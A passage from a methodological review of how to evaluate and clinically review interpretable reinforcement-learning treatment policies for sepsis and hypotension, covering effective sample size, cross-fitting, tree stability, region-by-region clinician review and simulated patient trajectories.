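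In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) divided the same patients' records into blocks of different lengths. For one family of policies, the effective sample size was 306 to 341 with eight-hour blocks and 26 to 50 with one-hour blocks, because shorter blocks mean more decisions and more chances for a policy to differ from the recorded treatment. Among the candidate policies, estimated values were close to the maximum of 100 where the effective sample was small and declined as it grew, so selecting the highest estimate would have meant selecting one of the policies with the least data support.

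The same pattern explains why random treatment scored highest in Matsson and colleagues' sepsis data. Its effective sample was only 1.6 patients, compared with 2,297 for current practice. Readable policies can have the same problem. Their readable policy of choosing the treatment with the best outcome among the three most common also scored well, but its effective sample was about 7. The policy that kept all three treatments scored lower, with an effective sample of 629.

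A recent study reports a much more convincing-looking interval despite a very small effective sample. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to propose doses as clinicians would and a second model to choose among the proposals. On a scale from −1 to +1, they estimated a gain over current practice of 0.214, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. The effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500 patients, and one patient carried two thirds of the total weight. The interval is narrow partly because the researchers held the fitted models fixed and capped extreme ratios, which made up 47% of all ratios. The estimate also uses outcome predictions learned from many more patients, but by the end of a stay the correction to those predictions depends on about two people. Even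 a model that only imitated clinicians had an effective sample size of 2.46, because small differences at each step compound.

No standard minimum exists. Sun and Tang set their cutoffs by hand, from 40 to 275 for the policies above. Pei and colleagues used an explicit standard at a second hospital. They mixed each policy with current practice until, at every time point, the effective sample was at least 10 patients or 10% of the validation group, whichever was larger, and no patient had more than 10% of the weight. The estimated gain there was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. The stricter standard may not fully explain the smaller gain, because the patients and treatment options also differed. A team could adopt a standard like this in advance and refuse to review any rule that fails it.

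An effective sample size can mislead if the estimated treatment probabilities behind it are wrong. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested this on public trial data with simulated outcomes and one treat-or-not decision per person. When Li replaced the true treatment probabilities with a single overall rate, higher effective sample sizes went with larger errors. The median relative error of the weighted estimate was 0.037 in the quarter of tests with the lowest effective sample sizes and 0.349 in the quarter with the highest. A single rate hides the differences in probability that should have made the weights uneven. Reviewers should therefore check whether the predicted treatment rates match the actual ones within each leaf. Li also found that effective sample size ranked candidate policies poorly within a single dataset, so it is more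 useful as a warning of thin evidence than as a way to choose between two rules.

### Several estimators and some deliberately simple policies

Importance weighting fails when few patients' treatment matches the policy, and a predictive model fails when it must extrapolate to treatments that similar patients rarely received. Running both can reveal such problems. In Pei and colleagues' data, random treatment had a value of +0.395 according to the predictive model and −1.498 according to a doubly robust estimate. The second value is impossible because the scale's minimum is −1. Gottesman and colleagues describe a similar problem with a model-based estimate of 70. A value of 50 already implied that nobody died, because their scoring reduced the reward for survival with each block of the stay.

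Agreement between estimators is weaker evidence of a policy's benefit than it seems. Both of Pei and colleagues' estimators favoured their policy over current practice, but both used the same outcome predictions. Zhao recommends reporting several estimators and treating their agreement as a diagnostic, because they can share wrong assumptions.

Simple comparison policies are easier for clinicians to interpret. They should include current practice, each treatment given to everyone, and, where it makes sense, no treatment and random treatment. These comparisons can also show that an evaluation method is worthless. Some studies plot mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. This plot would make almost any policy look good, because sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Mortality is often lowest where the gap is zero,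 but Gottesman and colleagues found the same U shape for random doses and for no treatment. For vasopressors, the curves for the learned policy, random doses, and no treatment were indistinguishable.

### Why a policy looks best on its own training data

An algorithm that picks the treatment with the best estimated result tends to pick estimates that are too good. Suppose that three treatments all have a true mortality of 40% in some leaf, and that each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The lowest of the three estimates will average about 35.8%, an apparent improvement of 4.2 points even though the treatments are equally good. A tree program also searches through many possible questions and thresholds, which gives it far more chances to pick an estimate that looks good only because of random error.

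Economists call this the winner's curse. According to *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), it biases the estimated value even when the individual errors average zero. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) says that evaluating by importance weighting avoids the curse if the learning algorithm never sees the test patients' outcomes.

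Cross-fitting does this without permanently setting patients aside. Researchers divide the patients into, say, five groups, fit the policy on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until every group has been the test group once. They have to refit the policy each time. Li found that refitting only the outcome model, while keeping a policy that had already seen all the data, made the estimate more optimistic than an ordinary doubly robust one. Refitting the policy as well reduced the bias by 58% to 92% across eight settings with known effects. When researchers report that they used cross-fitting, the review team should therefore ask which parts they refitted.

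The cross-fitted value estimates how well the tree-making procedure performs, since five rounds of fitting can produce five different trees. The committee is reviewing a sixth tree, fitted to all the patients. The distinction between procedure and tree hardly matters if the six trees are nearly the same, but if they differ, the committee needs an estimate for its own tree from patients the algorithm never used.

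### A readable tree for septic shock

The study by Zhang, Han and colleagues shows how much these checks can change the assessment of a policy. Septic shock is sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure and signs that the tissues are short of oxygen. Doctors normally start with the vasopressor norepinephrine. The decision was which of three strategies to use in the first three hours of shock: norepinephrine alone, norepinephrine with vasopressin but no epinephrine, or norepinephrine with epinephrine, with or without vasopressin. Each patient had only one decision, so the usable data did not shrink over a long series of decisions.

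After exclusions, the researchers had 2,415 patients from MIMIC-IV, a later release of the Boston hospital's intensive care records. Of these, 1,394 received norepinephrine alone, 683 also received vasopressin and 338 received epinephrine. The outcome was death in hospital within 14 days. The researchers fitted a policy tree of depth 2 to doubly robust scores. The tree first splits patients by their peak vasopressor dose in the six hours before shock, converted to an equivalent dose of norepinephrine in micrograms per kilogram per minute.

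| Peak earlier dose | Second question | Recommendation | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 or less | Age 60 or under | Norepinephrine alone | 401 |
| 0.16 or less | Age over 60 | Add epinephrine | 792 |
| Above 0.16 | Mean arterial pressure 57 or less | Add vasopressin | 440 |
| Above 0.16 | Mean arterial pressure above 57 | Add epinephrine | 782 |

This policy is about as readable as a policy can be. Much of it is plausible, since the first question separates patients by how much support their circulation already needed. An intensive care doctor might well object to the second line. In a meta-analysis the researchers cite, epinephrine had the highest rates of heart attack and poor blood flow to the limbs among drugs of its type, and older patients are at greater risk of both. This objection is useful, but it concerns the drug's safety, and the doctor still could not tell from the tree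 whether using its questions to choose treatment improves survival.

The estimated mortalities are more revealing:

| Policy | Estimated mortality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 47.31% | 40.70 to 56.77 |
| Norepinephrine alone for everyone | 46.67% | 43.48 to 54.92 |
| Vasopressin added for everyone | 48.28% | 41.92 to 51.49 |
| Epinephrine added for everyone | 37.01% | 29.43 to 47.59 |
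| Tree, scored on its own training data | 27.87% | 18.73 to 32.34 |
| Tree, cross-fitted | 37.89% | None reported |

On its training data, the tree appears to lower mortality by 19.4 points compared with current practice. Cross-fitting reduces that benefit by 10.0 points, a little over half. The models behind the doubly robust scores were already cross-fitted, so the optimism came from choosing the tree on the same data used to evaluate it. The interval around the training estimate doesn't account for this optimism, and its upper limit of 32.34% is well below the cross-fitted estimate.

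The tree compares less favorably with a single treatment for everyone. Adding epinephrine for every patient, without using any of the three questions, gives an estimated mortality 0.88 points lower than the tree's. The difference is far too small to mean that the tree is harmful, particularly because the fixed strategy was selected as the best of three, which slightly favors it. But the study gives no evidence that the questions reduce mortality. *Enabling Decision-Making with the Modified Causal Forest* (2024) describes earlier work that uses cross-validation to test whether a learned policy does significantly better than one treatment for everyone.

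One could still argue for the tree. It recommends epinephrine for 65% of patients, so if mortality is about equal, it would spare the other 35% the drug's side effects. But the algorithm searched for a different benefit, and someone would have to estimate the side effects before claiming this one.

The figures also do not justify giving everyone epinephrine. The tree recommends it for 1,574 patients, based on 338 who received it. Zhang, Han and colleagues repeated the treatment comparisons, but did not re-estimate the tree's value, in 568 patients from eICU, a database covering many American hospitals. Compared with norepinephrine alone, adding epinephrine changed estimated mortality by −9.66 points in the first database (95% interval −19.36 to −0.11) and by +0.73 in the second (−26.10 to +28.44). Among patients on a low dose at the start of shock, below 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute,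 the estimates were −10.87 and −13.72. Both are reductions, but both intervals include zero, and the second runs from −48.24 to +9.47. The researchers present the tree as a summary of where effects may differ and advise against using it to make decisions.

Two smaller points are worth raising with them. The unadjusted mortalities of the three treatment groups, weighted by group size, average about 43.5%, but the estimated mortality under current practice is 47.31%. These figures should be close, because both describe the treatment patients actually received. The study reweighted its data to account for patients who moved to other hospitals, which might explain the gap. The paper's discussion also describes giving everyone epinephrine as having "underperformed" clinicians, although its estimated mortality was lower, at 37.01% against 47.31%. A table for reviewers should state whether higher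 or lower values are better.

### Whether the splits survive refitting

If a slightly different group of patients would have produced a tree with different questions, a doctor's approval of the questions is worth less. Researchers can test this by bootstrapping. They draw patients at random from the original group, allowing repeats, until they have a new group of the same size, then fit the tree again.

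Zhang, Han and colleagues did this 2,000 times. The most common first variable came first in only about 20% of the trees. A committee could have reviewed a tree that began with a different variable, and might have found a good medical explanation for that one too.

Counting only identical trees would be too strict, because an age threshold that moves from 60 to 61 is no cause for concern. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) checks refitted versions of a predictive model in stages. It compares whether they split on a variable at all, whether the first split is the same and whether the whole structure matches, and then measures how far the thresholds move. Five refits agreed on the whole structure for 71% of variables, and the thresholds of recurring rules typically moved by 0.08 standard deviations. Small readable trees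 can therefore be fairly stable, although predicting an outcome is usually easier than estimating which treatment improves it.

Two trees can split patients on different variables and still give most of them the same advice, because variables such as blood pressure and vasopressor dose are related. The report to clinicians should therefore include the share of patients whose recommendation changes between refits. If the splits change but the advice stays the same, reviewers can trust the advice somewhat more than the explanation. If the advice changes too, there is not yet a settled rule to review. According to *Enabling Decision-Making with the Modified Causal Forest*, how to formally test the stability of policy trees is still an open question.

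### Figures to send with each line

Clinicians read a rule one line at a time, so a single average for the whole policy is not enough. Each line should come with:

- the number of patients it covers, and how many of them received each treatment
- the effective sample size behind its estimate, and the largest share of the weight that any one patient carries
- the estimated outcome under the recommended treatment and under the next best one, in patients not used to fit the rule, with an interval for the difference
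- the change in estimated outcome if the line's last question is removed and the two groups receive the same treatment
- how often the question recurs in refitted rules, the range of its threshold, and how often patients on this line keep the same recommendation

The fourth figure would have been the most useful one for the septic shock tree. Among patients aged 65 or over, adding epinephrine changed estimated mortality by −16.67 points compared with norepinephrine alone, while among younger patients the change was −0.03. That gap seems to support the tree's question about age, but in the second database the estimate for older patients shrank to −4.13, with an interval from −38.00 to +25.89. These comparisons use a cutoff of 65 and include patients on all doses, so they do not test the tree's question exactly, but a doctor who saw them beside that line would know how weak the evidence for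 it is.

A cover sheet should give the overall results for the policy and for simple comparison policies, show the results from each estimator, and describe the patients left out. If a question in the rule does not improve its performance on unseen patients, the statisticians can remove it and estimate the shorter rule's benefit before the meeting. These figures cannot reveal bias from differences in illness severity that the hospital never recorded, and a large effective sample would only make the biased estimate more precise.

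## Reading the rule with a clinical team

Once a rule has passed the statistical checks, clinicians can ask whether it makes medical sense. The most fully documented review of this kind is in the 2022 study of hypotension (low blood pressure) by Zhang, Wang and colleagues. They published the displays that clinicians read and described what the clinicians thought of particular recommendations. They claim only that people can inspect the policy, not that it is correct.

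### From 15,653 stays to 19 regions

The study used 15,653 first intensive care stays at the Boston hospital, each with at least three mean arterial pressure readings below 65. The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each stay into hourly steps and described each hour by 123 variables. The treatment options were fluids, vasopressors, both, or neither. Patients received neither in 83% of the hours. About 11% of patients died in hospital within 30 days.

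The researchers put three quarters of the stays (11,739) in the training set and the other 3,914 in the test set. They then kept only the hours with a pressure below 65, which left 102,844 time points for training and 34,549 for testing.

In the lecture *Towards Better Healthcare with AIs Made for Human Validation*, Doshi-Velez, the study's senior author, sums up the idea as "Optimize only when Doctors Disagree". Where nearly all doctors treat a kind of patient the same way, the policy follows current practice. Finding the disagreements and choosing a treatment for each takes four steps.

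**Similarity.** The program first ranked the variables by how well they predicted the doctors' treatment and kept the top 20. The researchers added others that clinicians considered important, such as whether carbon dioxide in the blood was between 21 and 29 mEq/L. The similarity of two patient-hours x and x′ is

k(x, x′) = exp(−Σⱼ [wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)]²)

where wⱼ is the weight of variable j. Identical patients score 1. The program adjusts the weights to predict treatment as well as it can, and patients count as neighbours if they score at least 0.95. Two patients who differ only in a variable with a weight of 1 can be at most 0.23 units apart. If the weight is 0.1, they can be 2.3 units apart and still be neighbours.

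A measurement that doctors ignored therefore gets little weight, even if it matters for survival. In a study of seizures in 995 critically ill patients, Parikh, Lanners and colleagues (2023) instead learned similarity from the features that affected the outcome (*Safe and Interpretable Estimation of Optimal Treatment Regimes*). For the hypotension policy, a reviewer should ask which measurements have low weights and whether doctors were right to ignore them.

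**Disagreement.** A treatment counts as an option for a patient if at least 20 neighbours received it. A patient-hour with two or more options is a decision point. Suppose a patient has 150 neighbours, and 110 received vasopressors alone, 30 received both treatments and 10 received neither. The policy may then recommend vasopressors alone or both treatments, but it may not recommend giving neither.

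**Clustering.** The program starts with all decision points in one cluster and keeps splitting any cluster in which patients on different treatments differ by more than one standard deviation in the average of some variable. It also splits a cluster if over 20% of patient courses leave it and return within three time steps, because such loops can make it look as if a patient could put off any outcome forever. The final clusters are the decision regions.

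The first splitting rule is rather loose. If a measurement is roughly normally distributed, a region can pass even when about 84% of the patients on one treatment are above the average for the other. A region can therefore contain noticeably sicker patients on one treatment than on another.

**Solving.** The researchers merged consecutive hours in the same region into one visit and dropped the hours outside any region. As in the AI Clinician, the program then values each treatment by where it leads. Suppose that after vasopressors 70% of patients survive, 20% move to a region where the chance of survival is 50%, and 10% die. Vasopressors are then worth 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.80. If no treatment leads to survival for 60%, to the same region for 35% and to death for 5%, it is worth 0.775, and the policy recommends vasopressors. (The real calculation also discounts later rewards by 2% per step.)

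The paper pays too little attention to how visits are labelled. A visit counts as "both" if the patient got fluids and later vasopressors, and as "no treatment" only if the patient got neither. Someone whose pressure recovers within an hour may leave the region before anyone gives anything, while someone who stays there for ten hours will probably receive something. "No treatment" may therefore look better than it is, because some patients went untreated only because they recovered quickly. In *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, a framework by data scientists and cardiologists, Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025) recommend defining the treatment decision with clinicians before collecting any data. They want a single decision at a well-defined moment, based only on what was known before it.

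The researchers repeated the last step with three rewards:

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Survival | 1 if the patient is alive after 30 days, 0 if not |
| Mortality probability | At each step, minus the share who died among patients in the same region on the same treatment |
| Blood pressure | At each step, from −1 to 0 depending on the average pressure in the next region; −1 for death, 0 for survival |

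The result is 19 regions in which more than ten patients received each of at least two treatments. A team has 57 recommendations to read, one per region for each of the three rewards.

### A question for each display

One figure showed how often clinicians chose each treatment in each region, alongside the recommendations under the three rewards. Another gave the average measurements of patients in each region. Other displays showed how those measurements were expected to change after each treatment and which regions the patients moved to next. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did not publish a script for reading these displays, but each one suggests a question.

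| Item | Question | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Average measurements | Who are these patients, and would you treat them all alike? | The averages fit no patient you recognise, or two different kinds |
| Your own choice | What would you give, and what else would you need to know? | The choice depends on something the records lack |
| Current practice | Why might colleagues choose differently? | One treatment probably went to sicker patients |
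| Patients per treatment | How many patients is this based on? | One more death would change the advice |
| Recommendations | Does the advice change with the reward? | It does, and nobody has decided which goal is right here |
| Expected changes | Do the measurements respond as they should? | Blood pressure falls after a vasopressor |
| Next regions | Could patients get there so soon? | They improve or worsen implausibly fast |

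Reviewers should write down their own choice before they see what anyone else chose, including other doctors. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of sepsis decisions with critical care teams, included a display of what clinicians had done in similar cases, without the outcomes. It points out that clinicians could take the most common action as a recommendation.

Averages can also hide differences between patients in the same region. An average lactate of 4 (lactate rises when tissues are short of oxygen) could describe a region where everyone is near 4, or one where half the patients are at 2 and half at 6. Most doctors would treat those halves differently, so they need to see the spread. Only the program can assign patients to regions, so a doctor who recognises the typical patient of region 6 may still not know whether a less typical patient belongs in region 6 or region 7.

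The team should also ask which patients must never receive each treatment, because *Policy Learning with Observational Data* warns about missing contraindications. Requiring 20 neighbours on a treatment gives some protection, but only if the variables that define a neighbour include the contraindication.

The same questions work for a tree, with the path to each leaf replacing the average measurements. In the septic shock tree by Zhang, Han and colleagues, the two high-dose leaves add vasopressin at lower blood pressures and epinephrine at higher ones. Doctors usually add vasopressin first and keep epinephrine for patients who still do not respond, so the tree gives the later drug to the patients with better blood pressure. This departure from usual practice does not prove that the tree is wrong, but a doctor who had written down a choice for both leaves would probably notice it and could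 then check how much the split on blood pressure adds to the estimated benefit.

### What the readers made of the regions

The regions are numbered from highest blood pressure to lowest. Doctors gave less treatment in the low-numbered regions, and the policies recommended less there, as one would hope. Doctors most often chose vasopressors, with or without fluids, in 10 of the 19 regions, while the policies tended to recommend them in 7 or 8. The policies' restraint is plausible, according to the paper, because recent studies suggest that intensive care patients often get too much fluid.

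It discusses five regions in detail:

| Region | Patients | Doctors' choices | Policy | Readers' view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Borderline low pressure, other measurements not worrying | Vasopressors, with or without fluids | Nothing, except under the blood pressure reward | Restraint may be reasonable |
| 6 | High recent doses of fluids and vasopressors, high oxygen needs | Vasopressors or both | Both | Doctors may fear fluid in the lungs; investigate |
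| 7 | High recent doses of vasopressors | More often vasopressors alone | Both | Doctors may hesitate over more vasopressors; investigate |
| 17 and 18 | Lowest pressures, high lactate | Divided | Nothing, under the blood pressure and mortality goals | Any choice may end badly; discuss |

**Region 2** is the best argument for showing several rewards together. The policy agrees with the doctors if the goal is higher blood pressure, but recommends no treatment if the goal is survival. The readers suspected that doctors were reacting to the pressure reading even though lactate, urine output and oxygen needs gave no cause for concern. A team can usefully debate that suspicion. However, the evidence for not treating is weaker than it looks if many of the untreated visits were quick recoveries.

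In region 6, the readers had a good medical reason to doubt the policy. These patients had already received a lot of fluid and needed extra oxygen, so more fluid could make their breathing worse. The study did not check whether this had happened in patients who received both treatments.

The explanation for region 7 does not fit the disagreement. Doctors there mostly gave vasopressors alone, while the policy adds fluids. Reluctance to give more vasopressors cannot explain why doctors left out the fluids. The readers may have had a better reason than the paper records, but the passage shows how easily an expert can supply a plausible explanation for a recommendation, and why someone should compare that explanation with the actual choices.

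Regions 17 and 18 contain the sickest patients, and the advice not to treat them resembles the minimal treatment that Gottesman and colleagues found in their sepsis policies. The paper suggests that doctors may have seen no way to save these patients, and that the algorithm learned that treatment brings little benefit. Information missing from these patients' records may also partly explain the advice.

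The reward definitions suggest another possible cause, which the paper does not discuss. The blood pressure reward subtracts 1 point, once, when a patient dies, but it can subtract almost as much at every step while a patient is alive with very low pressure. Three steps at −0.8 followed by recovery total −2.4 before discounting, which is lower than the −1 for dying at once. The mortality probability reward also subtracts points at every step, and it adds no penalty for the death itself. Both rewards can therefore favour a treatment after which patients die sooner. The survival reward has no such per-step penalty, so a reviewer should first compare the treatments recommended under it for these two regions, and then ask the programmers to rerun the other rewards with a much larger penalty for death.

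None of these discussions established that a recommendation was wrong. That would take evidence beyond the readers' opinion, such as a coding fault, a trial result or a physiological impossibility. The study does report that clinicians' feedback in earlier rounds led the researchers to add variables and to restrict the policy to patients with a pressure below 65. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version with 555,196 training time points and 33 regions. The later version has less than a fifth as many time points. These changes were substantial, but they concerned which patients the policy should cover and how to describe them, and the clinicians could perhaps have suggested them before any learning began.

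### What the scores measure

The researchers estimated each policy's value by weighted importance sampling, which divides the weighted sum of the outcomes by the sum of the weights.

| Policy | Score | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | −0.67 ± 0.04 | 1,000 |
| Blood pressure reward | −0.44 ± 0.03 | 771 |
| Mortality probability reward | −0.48 ± 0.03 | 785 |
| Survival reward | −0.30 ± 0.02 | 705 |

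All four scores combine blood pressure with death, so the gain of 0.37 in the last row does not mean 37 more survivors per 100 patients. At each step the patient gets between −1 and 0 depending on blood pressure, and at the end −1 for death or 0 for survival. If 11% of the test patients died, as in the whole group, removing the penalty for every death would raise the score by about 0.11. In that case, most of the 0.37 must come from better blood pressure or less time with low pressure.

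The order of the policies is also odd. The scoring scale is nearly the same as the blood pressure reward, so the policy that maximises that reward should come first or close to it, but the survival policy scored 0.14 higher. Either the 19-region model predicts patients' courses imperfectly, or the estimates are less certain than the margins suggest, because the margins come from only five random resamplings of the test data.

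As a further check, the researchers estimated that lactate would fall by 0.06 under current practice and by 0.08 under two of the learned policies. They describe this performance as similar.

The effective sample sizes are large for this field. When researchers evaluate current practice against itself, every stay has the same weight, so the effective sample size of 1,000 implies that each estimate used about 1,000 of the 3,914 test stays. The effective sample sizes for the learned policies are 70% to 79% of that. Merging hours into visits makes them much larger because it leaves fewer decisions per stay. The researchers also capped the largest 5% of the weights, which raises the effective sample size but can bias the estimate.

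The test patients were probably not new to the researchers. The 2021 and 2022 papers both report 15,653 stays, with 11,739 for training and 3,914 for testing, but neither states whether the split was the same. If it was, the team had seen scores from the test patients before making the final version. If the researchers drew a new split, about three quarters of the new test patients had been in the earlier training set. Either way, the final score is not an independent test of the policy, which went through several rounds of revision.

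The 2022 paper also presents the gain of 0.37, compared with 0.15 in an earlier round, as a sign that feedback improved the policy. It may have, but the patients and variables changed too. In the 2021 paper, current practice scored −1.11 and the learned policies −0.93 or −0.94, so the score for current practice changed between the papers by more than the gain. To measure the effect of the feedback, the researchers would have to score the policies from before and after the feedback on the same held-out patients, with the same reward.

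### Fifty charts without reasons

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried to find out why doctors chose different treatments from those the policy recommended. They picked 50 patients whose treatment differed from the recommendation and read the progress notes from around that time. The notes contained general plans, such as "wean vasopressor as tolerated" or "optimize preload" (adjust how well the heart fills between beats), but none gave a reason for the specific treatment.

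This is a serious problem for reviewers, because the reasons are what they most need in regions such as 6 and 7. If the notes had said that doctors withheld fluids after hearing crackles in the lungs, the team would have known that a variable was missing. Without recorded reasons, another doctor has to guess. In two of three patient examples in the paper, the readers made the sensible guess that the low pressure probably followed sedation for intubation. A hospital that wants to review such a policy could ask doctors to record a one-line reason when they treat a patient, at least in the regions where they disagree.

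### Who did the reading

The paper does not report how many clinicians read the regions, how experienced they were, how long they took or how often they disagreed. According to its contributions statement, all eight authors helped interpret the results. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also name the author who reviewed the charts, and list that author's affiliations as an engineering institute in Lisbon and an IT company. The 2021 version reports that intensive care doctors easily inspected the region averages, but not how many doctors did so.

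Reviewers who helped build a policy know its data well, which helps them spot faults, but they also have a stake in it and have seen its earlier versions. A doctor from another hospital might have been less willing to accept the restraint in region 2, or might have thought it obvious. Because each region has only one combined opinion, nobody can tell whether the reviewers agreed.

Both papers say that a black-box policy would not have allowed this kind of discussion. Clinicians could not have read such a policy as a whole, but the researchers did not test whether reading the whole policy helps clinicians find errors. To test that, they would have needed to show similar clinicians sample recommendations from a black-box policy with the same faults, then count the faults each group found. Clinicians might have raised the objections about fluids in region 6 just as quickly after seeing a few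 patient cases.

### Reviews since 2022

*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same research group, describes the 2022 method as a heuristic without theoretical guarantees. The new method changes a treatment only if the data contain enough similar cases and the estimated result is at least as good as under current practice. Otherwise it defers to the doctor. On the hypotension data, with a minimum of 50 similar cases, it deferred more than 95% of the time, and it was the only method in the comparison with an estimated value above that of current practice.

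They argue that a physician could review so few changes much faster, but they do not report anyone doing so. For continuous measurements such as blood pressure, the program works out each recommendation from the patient's nearest neighbours in the stored data. It does not produce a list of regions that a team could review beforehand, so the team would have to make one or review a sample of recommendations.

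The guarantee would not make up for a missing review either. It limits how much worse the policy can be than current practice, and the limit depends on the number of similar cases. With the 2022 study's discount of 0.98, 50 cases and 95% confidence, the permitted loss is at least 8.7 times the highest possible policy value, so the guarantee rules out nothing. Even under the most favourable assumptions, the guarantee would need roughly 3,750 similar cases to rule anything out.

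Work from 2025 and 2026 offers more readable rules and better screens for reviewing them, but apparently none of it documents clinicians reading a whole rule, as the 2022 study did. *From Black Box to Bedside* (Lan, Yu and Charles, 2025) turns a neural network's sepsis policy into shallow decision trees. Doctors could read such a tree, but their approval would apply only if the hospital used the tree instead of the network. Matsson and colleagues judged their trees by estimated value. Pei and colleagues designed a screen that shows a clinician each four-hour state with the chosen dose and a written rationale, and lets the clinician edit the result. The edits only demonstrate the screen and are not part of the policy that Pei and colleagues evaluated.

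*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), a study of prediction, provides a better model for the review itself. Three intensive care clinicians each assessed the same 72 cases. They first estimated the patient's survival and noted missing information without seeing the program's output or the real outcome. They then rated how plausible the program's prediction was, from 1 to 5, and could record a safety concern. The sample deliberately included correct and incorrect predictions, and the study describes a reviewer's training and experience.

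Researchers could use the same design for the hypotension policy. Three clinicians who had not worked on the policy would choose a treatment for each of its 19 regions from the average measurements alone. They would see current practice and the policy's recommendations only after choosing. The researchers could also put known errors into some of the regions and give another group of clinicians an opaque policy with the same errors.

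## Inspecting individual patient courses

The clinicians who read the 19 hypotension regions could object to a recommendation, but they could rarely tell from the displays what had produced it. Ji and colleagues instead picked a few individual patients for whom the AI Clinician's advice or predictions looked odd, compared the predictions with the hospital notes, and traced the oddities back to the data. They call this trajectory inspection, where a trajectory is one patient's sequence of states, treatments and outcome. A team can use it even on a policy far too large to read in full.

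### Choosing patients and simulating their stays

The method needs a policy and a model of how patients change from one step to the next, such as the AI Clinician's transition probabilities. Starting from a state in a real patient's stay, the program looks up the policy's dose, draws the next state at random from the probabilities for that dose, and repeats until the simulated patient survives, dies or reaches 20 steps. Each run can differ, so Ji and colleagues simulated five courses per patient.

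The researchers looked for two kinds of patients. The first had unusually aggressive advice, meaning states where the policy recommended a higher dose than usual and clinicians chose that dose at most 1% of the time. The second had surprisingly good predicted outcomes, meaning starting states from which simulated patients did far better than the real ones had. A reviewer then read the patient's notes beside the simulated courses and listed whatever was medically implausible. The researchers tested each suspicion on the whole dataset, because one odd course could be due to chance.

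For their test, they rebuilt the AI Clinician from 20,090 admissions with its published code. The code left out the Elixhauser index, a score for the patient's other illnesses, and covered up to 80 hours of each stay instead of 72, so a committee that had read only the published description would have been wrong about both.

### A patient recovering from heart surgery

The search for aggressive advice found 15 states. Ji and colleagues examined one in which nearly all measurements were normal apart from a slightly raised white blood cell count. Of the 632 times this state occurred, clinicians most often (161 times) gave no vasopressor and 30 ml of fluid over four hours, probably only to keep the drip line open. The policy recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute, which clinicians had chosen six times.

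One of these patients was a woman who had just had coronary bypass surgery. She had needed fluids and vasopressors early on, but by 20 hours into her stay, when the simulations began, her doctors had stopped or greatly reduced both. Radiology notes from about hour 12 described signs of fluid in her lungs, and the doctors later gave her diuretics to remove fluid. She went home five days after the operation. The policy would have restarted the fluids and vasopressors, and the extra fluid could have made her lungs worse.

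The simulated courses were stranger than the advice. In two of the five, the patient left intensive care within four hours of her first simulated vasopressor dose, and in most of the five she left while still on the drug. Doctors normally wean patients off vasopressors and monitor them before they leave intensive care. The simulated patient's blood pressure also barely changed in the time block after the dose, although these drugs work within half an hour. In one course she received 0.675 micrograms per kilogram per minute between hours 32 and 36, and her pressure did not rise until hours 40 to 44.

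*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024) offers a possible explanation for such weak responses. Clinicians may treat similar patients so similarly that the records contain little information about what the drugs do. In the paper's preliminary tests, information about treatments did not significantly improve predictions of how severe a patient's sepsis would become. If this explanation is right, a more elaborate simulator would not help much. *Medical world models* (2026), a review of newer patient simulators, warns that a wrong simulator can amplify bias in the policies that researchers derive from it.

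### A patient with lung cancer

The search for surprisingly good simulated outcomes identified a man who had collapsed before admission. He had pneumonia, more than a litre of fluid around his right lung, and a large mass that turned out to be stage IIIA lung cancer. Twelve days after the end of the recorded trajectory, he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care, and he died shortly afterwards. In all five simulated courses he survived for at least 90 days, and in two he left intensive care within four hours. The model had no variable for the tumour, which fluids and vasopressors could not treat.

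Five survivals out of five are weaker evidence than they seem. If patients in that state had an 80% chance of survival, all five simulated patients would survive about a third of the time, and a real patient who died would have been unlucky. The search also favours states whose real patients did badly, so some of the gaps it finds between simulated and real outcomes will be due to chance. This case is convincing because the notes give a cause of death that the model could not have accounted for.

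The simulated man is also only a typical member of his starting state. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, tried to simulate the same patient under different treatment. They inferred from the recorded course which chance factors had been at work and kept those fixed. This requires an assumption that no data can test. For example, if half of all patients survive on drug A and half on drug B, the drugs might save the same half or opposite halves, and the records would look identical either way. Oberst and Sontag chose an assumption that fits ordinary ideas about causes, but tried the method only on synthetic sepsis patients. Ji and colleagues avoided the assumption by simulating new courses.

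### Testing the suspicions on all the records

The early departures came partly from data preparation. The program cut each record off after 20 four-hour blocks, then added a final step from the patient's last state to "survived" or "died", depending on the outcome at 90 days. A patient who was still critically ill at 80 hours therefore seemed to leave immediately. The model does not account for how long a patient has been there, so it spreads these false departures over the whole stay.

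Suppose patients spend 1,000 blocks in some state. In 100 of these the record reaches its limit, and in 50 of the other 900 the patient leaves or dies. The true chance of an ending is 50/900, or 5.6% per block, but the model estimates 150/1,000, or 15%, because it also counts the 100 records that reached their limit as endings. After five blocks in that state, 56% of simulated stays would be over instead of 25%.

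To confirm the bias, Ji and colleagues simulated patients under the clinicians' own treatment choices. The simulated stays should have been about as long as the real ones, but many more were short. Komorowski and colleagues had earlier compared only the average lengths, which makes the mismatch harder to see. Gottesman and colleagues got an impossibly high value from their own sepsis model, perhaps for a similar reason. Even if every patient survived, that value would require stays about half as long as the real ones.

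Discharge on vasopressors was also common throughout the simulations:

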